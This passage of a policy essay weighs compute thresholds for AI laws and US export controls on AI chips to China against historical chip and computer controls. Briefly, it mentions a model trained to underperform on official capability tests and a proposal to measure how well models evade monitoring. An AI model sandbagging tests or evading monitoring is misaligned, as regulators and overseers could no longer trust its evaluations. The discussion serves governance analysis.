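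Lowering the threshold also causes problems. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, regulators would have to cut it from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 within two years to keep covering the same capability. A training run of that size would cost less than $5 million, so the law would start to cover startups and some universities. Regulators probably can't keep covering the same capability and exempt small developers for long. Heim doubts that the threshold must always follow improvements in algorithms. Regulators may care most about abilities that nobody has seen before, and these are likely to appear first in the largest models.

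### Tying the threshold to the frontier

That reasoning supports a threshold that rises with the compute used to train the largest models. A law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This would keep the number of covered models small without requiring a vote on a new figure.

In 2000, officials considered similar plans for computers, such as a cutoff based on the Top500 list of supercomputers, but adopted none of them. A cutoff based on rank would have lifted controls on older machines that were still useful for designing weapons.

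This problem would be worse for AI. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Suppose the biggest run today uses 10^27 operations and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26. If the biggest run grows fivefold in a year, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. Over the same year, the compute needed to match a model at the old threshold falls to 1.7 × 10^25, about one-thirtieth of the new threshold. The first company to build such a model would have to report on it, but a company that matched it a year later would not. By then regulators would at least have the first company's reports to learn from.

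A moving threshold also requires a reliable figure for the compute used in the largest training run. Supercomputer owners often want to appear on the Top500 list, but AI developers have commercial reasons to keep their training compute secret.

### Testing capabilities directly

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The definition would cover an efficient model that could help build a weapon, but not a large model that couldn't.

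An early draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Legislators dropped that clause under political pressure, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly because it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Capability tests have the same weaknesses as Linpack, the speed test that officials considered for computers. Results vary with the setup, and developers may find ways around the test. Ho and colleagues note that a model's scores depend heavily on how testers phrase their questions, what tools they give it and how long they let it compute. Most AI tests become too easy within months or years. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation might also train its model to do badly on the official test. Computer makers had less reason to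 aim for low scores, because their customers also compared speeds.

Testing also comes late, because the model has to exist first. If the law applied only to models that had failed a test, somebody would have to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, and compute is a sensible way to choose. The EU uses both compute and testing. A compute threshold decides which developers are covered at first, and evidence about capabilities can then add or remove developers. This approach deals with more of the known problems than any of the American laws do, but it depends on regulators learning about a dangerous small model in time.

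American officials have already reacted to capabilities without using a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before companies released such models, then settled in June for a voluntary one. Kaplan proposes testing what finished models can do and also measuring how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI systems. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. Some of these steps would need much more cooperation from companies than counting operations does.

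### Counting money instead

A law could also select developers by size. Company revenue is easy to audit, and new algorithms do not make the measure obsolete. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

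The closest equivalent in the computer export rules was the lower limit for military buyers, but exporters struggled to tell them from civilian ones. Revenue and spending are much easier to establish, so this fix has a better chance of working.

Thresholds based on revenue or spending still have gaps. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product or revenue would avoid the strictest duties in California and New York. Spending on a single model depends on which expenses are counted. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3, which covers only the final training run, is just above Michigan's $5 million minimum. As chips and methods improve, $5 million will also buy a more capable model every year.

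In California and New York, the strictest duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test. A large company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations would therefore have no duties under either law, so the revenue test does not fix the compute threshold. Applying the duties to developers that meet either condition would cover such companies, but it would also cover large companies whose AI models pose little danger. Legislators have mostly moved in the opposite direction, raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million while amending SB 53.

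## Whether the historical comparison holds for AI

Most of the older chip programs fell short of their aims, but some of the reasons do not apply to AI chips.

| Program | Effect on capability or production | Leakage | Capture | Life of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHSIC, 1980–1990 | Military chips perhaps three to five years sooner | Comparable chips on sale abroad by 1990 | Contractors got new subsidies before meeting old obligations | Export threshold outdated within six years |
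| SEMATECH, federal funding to 1996 | Cheaper research for members; role in the industry's recovery unproven | Suppliers sold to Japanese rivals | Large members set the agenda, but later gave up the subsidy | No performance threshold |
| US–Japan agreement, 1986 | Higher memory prices, which helped Korean producers | Cheap chips arrived through third countries | Chipmakers, then computer makers, set the American position | Price floor dropped after five years |
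| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Probably some delay, of uncertain length | More than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment in about a decade | Officials kept old items listed to avoid blame | Most personal computers controlled until 1990 |
| Computer thresholds, 1990s to 2006 | Harder work for some buyers; benefit never measured | Powerful clusters built from uncontrolled parts | Officials relied on manufacturers' forecasts | Threshold rose 27-fold in six years |
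| Clipper chip, 1993 | At most 20,000 AT&T devices sold | Free encryption programs had no government key | Police needs shaped the design | A researcher defeated the escrow in 1994 |
| AI chip controls, since 2022 | Less compute for Chinese companies, only partly because of the controls | Smuggling, rentals and stockpiles, on a disputed scale | Government takes a share of licensed sales | First limits replaced after 13 months |
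| Training-compute thresholds, since 2023 | More disclosure; other effects not yet clear | Leading models trained below 10^26 operations | Laws close to industry practice passed; stricter ones failed | Perhaps a year or two for a given capability |

Fixed performance thresholds went out of date in the older programs, and AI thresholds probably will too, because chips and algorithms are still improving. Leakage is harder to predict from the past because it depended on how many companies sold the product and whether buyers could build an equivalent from uncontrolled parts.

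### Fewer suppliers and larger orders

Export controls are easier to enforce when few companies make the product. In the 1990s many companies could build a fast computer from parts anyone could buy. Today TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips with machines that only ASML sells. ASML is the only seller partly because of American decisions in the 1990s about who could license the technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the analyst Emily Kilcrease, who says that virtually all chipmakers depend on some American tools or design software.

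Frontier developers also need far more chips than a weapons laboratory needed computers, so losing track of one shipment matters less than it did when a single computer could help design a warhead. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Officials therefore have few large buyers to supervise.

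Still, small shipments add up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

People disagree about how easy it is to hide large data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says satellites can easily detect undeclared ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China could hide clusters at aluminum smelters or near large dams, where heavy power use is normal. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts and a large smelter draws several hundred, so a smelter could plausibly hide a cluster of that size. A cluster of a million H100s would draw about 1.25 gigawatts and be much harder to disguise.

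Finding a data center is most useful in a country like Malaysia, where the United States can cut off further supplies or ask the local government to inspect it. If the data center is in China, American officials mostly learn that they failed to prevent it.

### Whether clustering is still a cheap way around

The computer thresholds failed because buyers could cheaply link ordinary machines that needed no license. Today's rules cover individual chips, and American companies also link theirs into clusters. A Chinese developer with weaker chips can therefore match an American cluster only by linking many more of its chips.

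Epoch AI compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's in 2026. At low precision, Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion, so matching 100,000 B300s would take 675,000 Ascend 950s. That is 45 percent of the 1.5 million AI chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make that year. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 per Ascend 950 and $40,000 per B300, the Huawei chips would cost $13.5 billion and the Nvidia chips $4 billion.

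This calculation assumes that the chips lose no time communicating. Inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but between racks the rate falls to 100. Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips with a much larger fast network that links up to 8,192 of them. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second into this network, but data going to a distant chip must pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well the network performs.

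Software can reduce the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips, but Huawei's software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Other Chinese developers have done better. Zhipu produced its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

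A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, is a bigger obstacle for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's computing output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied would raise that figure to only about 11 percent in 2028.

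Electricity looks like a weaker constraint. Older chips use more of it for the same work, but the technology policy expert Robert Atkinson says in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that Chinese companies are "happy to do that". Clustering older chips is therefore still possible, but expensive, and it uses chips that China cannot yet make in large enough numbers.

However, China might not need to match the United States in total compute. CSIS argues that it only needs to gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. In 2025, CSIS judged that China could match the largest American cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and could possibly build clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 later. If smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up a third of China's compute, the country had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in total. A cluster of 500,000 would take a quarter of that, which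 is feasible if the government is willing to take chips from other companies.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute alone at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so American companies have much more room to grow. CSIS expects pooling to stop working around 2030 if training a single model takes millions of chips by then.

### China compared with the Soviet Union

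The Soviet Union obtained much Western chip technology but struggled to use it. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese companies are much better at using the technology they get. China makes about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. When the United States cut Huawei off from 7-nanometer chips, the company built its 5G base stations with older 28-nanometer ones. It has since recruited former employees of ASML and other equipment makers for a research center meant to develop lithography machines.

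The solar example needs some caution because that industry could draw on Australian researchers and Californian venture capital. Progress has been slower in advanced chips, where the controls also cover production machines and memory. Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, had about four-fifths of the TPP of an H100, but the newer Ascend 950 has only about half. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used less silicon in the new chip because it now depends more on SMIC, which makes smaller pieces of silicon with fewer defects.

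| | Soviet Union, mid-1980s | China, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in leading chips | Four to six years for microprocessors | Three to four years for Huawei's AI chips |
| Output | 100 to 1,000 times fewer microprocessors than non-communist countries | About 25 times less AI compute from Huawei than from Nvidia |
| Trade with America's allies | Warsaw Pact countries made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade | Largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |

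China's lag in chips is only a little shorter than the Soviet Union's was. The bigger difference is that Chinese companies work around inferior chips across a large commercial industry, while Soviet weapon designers did so for a few military projects. Chinese AI models are months rather than years behind.

Defenders of strict controls emphasize the harm the chip shortage does to China. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. In early 2026 Zhipu had so few servers that it limited daily sign-ups for its coding service to 20 percent of their earlier level. According to the article, American companies can use the time the shortage gives them to establish themselves in other countries before Chinese companies can serve customers there.

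Lewis also wants American companies to win foreign markets, but thinks they should do it by selling to China. In his view, controls can make a rival's programs more expensive and its products worse, but these gains don't make up for the damage to American industry. He expects chip controls to leave China with stronger chip and AI industries, as he believes the computer controls of the 1990s did.

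The Asia Society article replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the current controls. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, which opposes broad chip bans, agrees that the spending came first, citing an estimate that Chinese governments have invested the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014. But subsidies alone do not give a company customers. Lewis's argument is stronger on this point, because Chinese AI developers had to consider Huawei when the United States blocked Nvidia's sales.

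### Allies then and now

A CoCom decision applied at once to all its members, of which there were seventeen by 1989. The United States now negotiates with one government at a time. After it announced controls on chipmaking machines, Chinese companies stocked up on ASML's older deep ultraviolet models before other governments acted. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also notes that no partner has an equivalent of the American rule covering foreign goods made with American technology.

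Allies also have less reason to help. Soviet forces threatened Western Europe directly, but China does not threaten the Netherlands or Germany in that way. South Korea and Taiwan are close to China, but they worry about provoking it and losing its market. "We won't be able to recover," the chairman of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, said of giving up that market.

China can also retaliate, whereas the Soviet Union had little ability to do so in advanced technology. China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. It also threatened to cut off South Korean companies that used its rare earths in equipment for American military contractors.

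These threats have also worked on the United States. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (Texas National Security Review), Mastanduno describes how Washington asked allies to restrict sales, then offered to relax its own controls in exchange for minerals and soybean purchases. An ally that has given up sales at American request may reasonably suspect that American companies will get those sales instead.

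The United States has one advantage it lacked under CoCom. To keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, it mainly needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, and both depend on some American technology. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". But such pressure has failed before. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to honor their contracts.

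Pressure also encourages companies to stop using American parts. Strict American rules led foreign satellite companies to do this, and the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005.

Some analysts want to rebuild a standing body for export controls. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because countries such as South Korea would have to choose openly between the United States and China. They would keep the list of controlled items short and limit it to those with direct military importance. Allies may not accept more than that, but an informal system relies heavily on their trust in the United States.

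Chatham House warns that changes in American policy make it hard for partners to plan. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted a trade blacklist to include Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, but that the Commerce Department had not. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) quotes President Trump's response to the dispute: "They both are acceptable but they are different views." An allied government would have good reason to wait until the dispute was settled.

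### What a delay is worth

If an export control delayed a rival by three years, the delay would equal about 7 percent of the 45 years CoCom lasted, and the Soviet Union remained a serious military threat throughout. If AI gave one country a decisive economic or military advantage within three years, the same delay would cover the whole period of competition.

Judgments about chip controls therefore depend on forecasts of AI progress. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask whether progress will lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing to the frontier. If superintelligence is achievable, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing, they would tighten controls "to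 the limits of enforceability". They think a narrow lead could be decisive in such a contest.

They would rely on controls much less if copying were easy. They think American controls would be "essentially useless" if China had its own supply of competitive chips. Controls could still delay it if it were catching up through distillation or theft. The evidence from 2026 better fits distillation or theft, since Chinese models are close to American ones but Chinese chips are not.

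Brookings used the same reasoning in February 2026 to support selling H200s to China. It thought AI progress had plateaued, which removed the main reason for giving up the sales. That premise looked wrong by April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability. The argument would still hold if decisive AI were decades away, because the United States would then lose sales for a long time in exchange for a delay that mattered little.

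Forecasts of when AI will become decisive also affect how much weight to give Lewis's warning. A new chip industry takes many years to build, so if AI becomes decisive within two or three years, a stronger Chinese industry would arrive too late to change the result. If that takes fifteen years, China might overcome the delay and keep the industry.

The choice of what to control also depends on timing. Blocking a shipment of finished chips reduces the compute available for next year's models, while blocking a lithography machine reduces a factory's chip output several years later. ITIF prefers controls on machines because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." That is a good argument over a decade, but someone who expects decisive AI by 2028 should care more about who has chips now.

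Short timelines weaken the case for controls in some respects. They leave less time for new restrictions to reduce China's existing stock of chips, and CSIS thinks pooling is most likely to work in the next few years. Defenders of controls can answer that a leading laboratory needs compute for experiments and for running its models as well as for one large training run. It would still be risky to assume that a national shortage will hold back the country's best-supplied laboratory.

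The value of a delay also depends on how the leader uses it. Lind thinks the United States should use the time to invest in research and skilled people. Sullivan and Feldman add that a country with a secure lead could slow its own development enough for safety work to keep up. Slowing down would be much harder for a company or government that expected to lose its lead within months.

### The comparison with enriched uranium

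In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium to keep them from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not rely on these controls to restrain China, because they expect the major powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one country lasting dominance.

Sellers would need a license identifying each chip and its buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips in person. Cameras designed to reveal tampering would monitor data centers between visits. Inspectors would also verify that old chips were disposed of, so nobody could declare them broken and then sell them.

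Much of what went wrong under CoCom matters less when the targets are groups such as terrorists. A terrorist group has no chip industry to build up and cannot threaten South Korea's supply of minerals. China would also have its own reasons to keep powerful AI from such groups, so it could help enforce the controls.

But the paper does not keep the two kinds of target entirely separate. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends licensed chips to China. Chinese officials would probably find it hard to cooperate with a tracking system that American officials were also using against Chinese companies.

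Another difficulty is that physics limits how little uranium a bomb can use, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 460 chips three years later, with the same training time. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips to prevent the same danger.

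A small group may not need to train a model, because it can download one or rent access to one. For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that chip controls are not enough, and also call for protecting model weights and blocking dangerous uses. Those measures would do little about a capable model that a developer had already published.

### Controls that worked quietly

Export controls that fail are easier to study than those that succeed. A smuggled chip may turn up in a court case or a dismantled product, but a sale that the controls prevented leaves little evidence. Soviet files on unfilled requests for Western technology are a rare exception. Much of the evidence on the computer thresholds comes from GAO, whose auditors are supposed to look for problems.

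Lewis deliberately lists cases in which controls backfired, such as the American refusal to sell drones to Turkey, which then built its own and became a strong competitor. The list can therefore show how controls fail but not how often. Some of the cases also have other possible explanations. For example, Lewis blames tighter controls for driving American machine tool companies out of business, but Japanese competitors were already taking their customers.

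He does mention a few successes, such as controls on designs for components of military jet engines, which he notes focused on know-how as well as finished products. A fair test would list all the controlled technologies, count how many the target obtained, and record how late it got them. Nobody has published such a count for CoCom. It might favor the controls less than their defenders expect, because undetected smuggling also leaves no record.

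The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China may also succeed. Like jet engines, the machines require know-how that few companies have, and nobody can replace one by linking several weaker ones. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had a prototype and hoped for volume production by 2027, but Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Even a working machine might take years to supply chips in quantity, as ASML's did.
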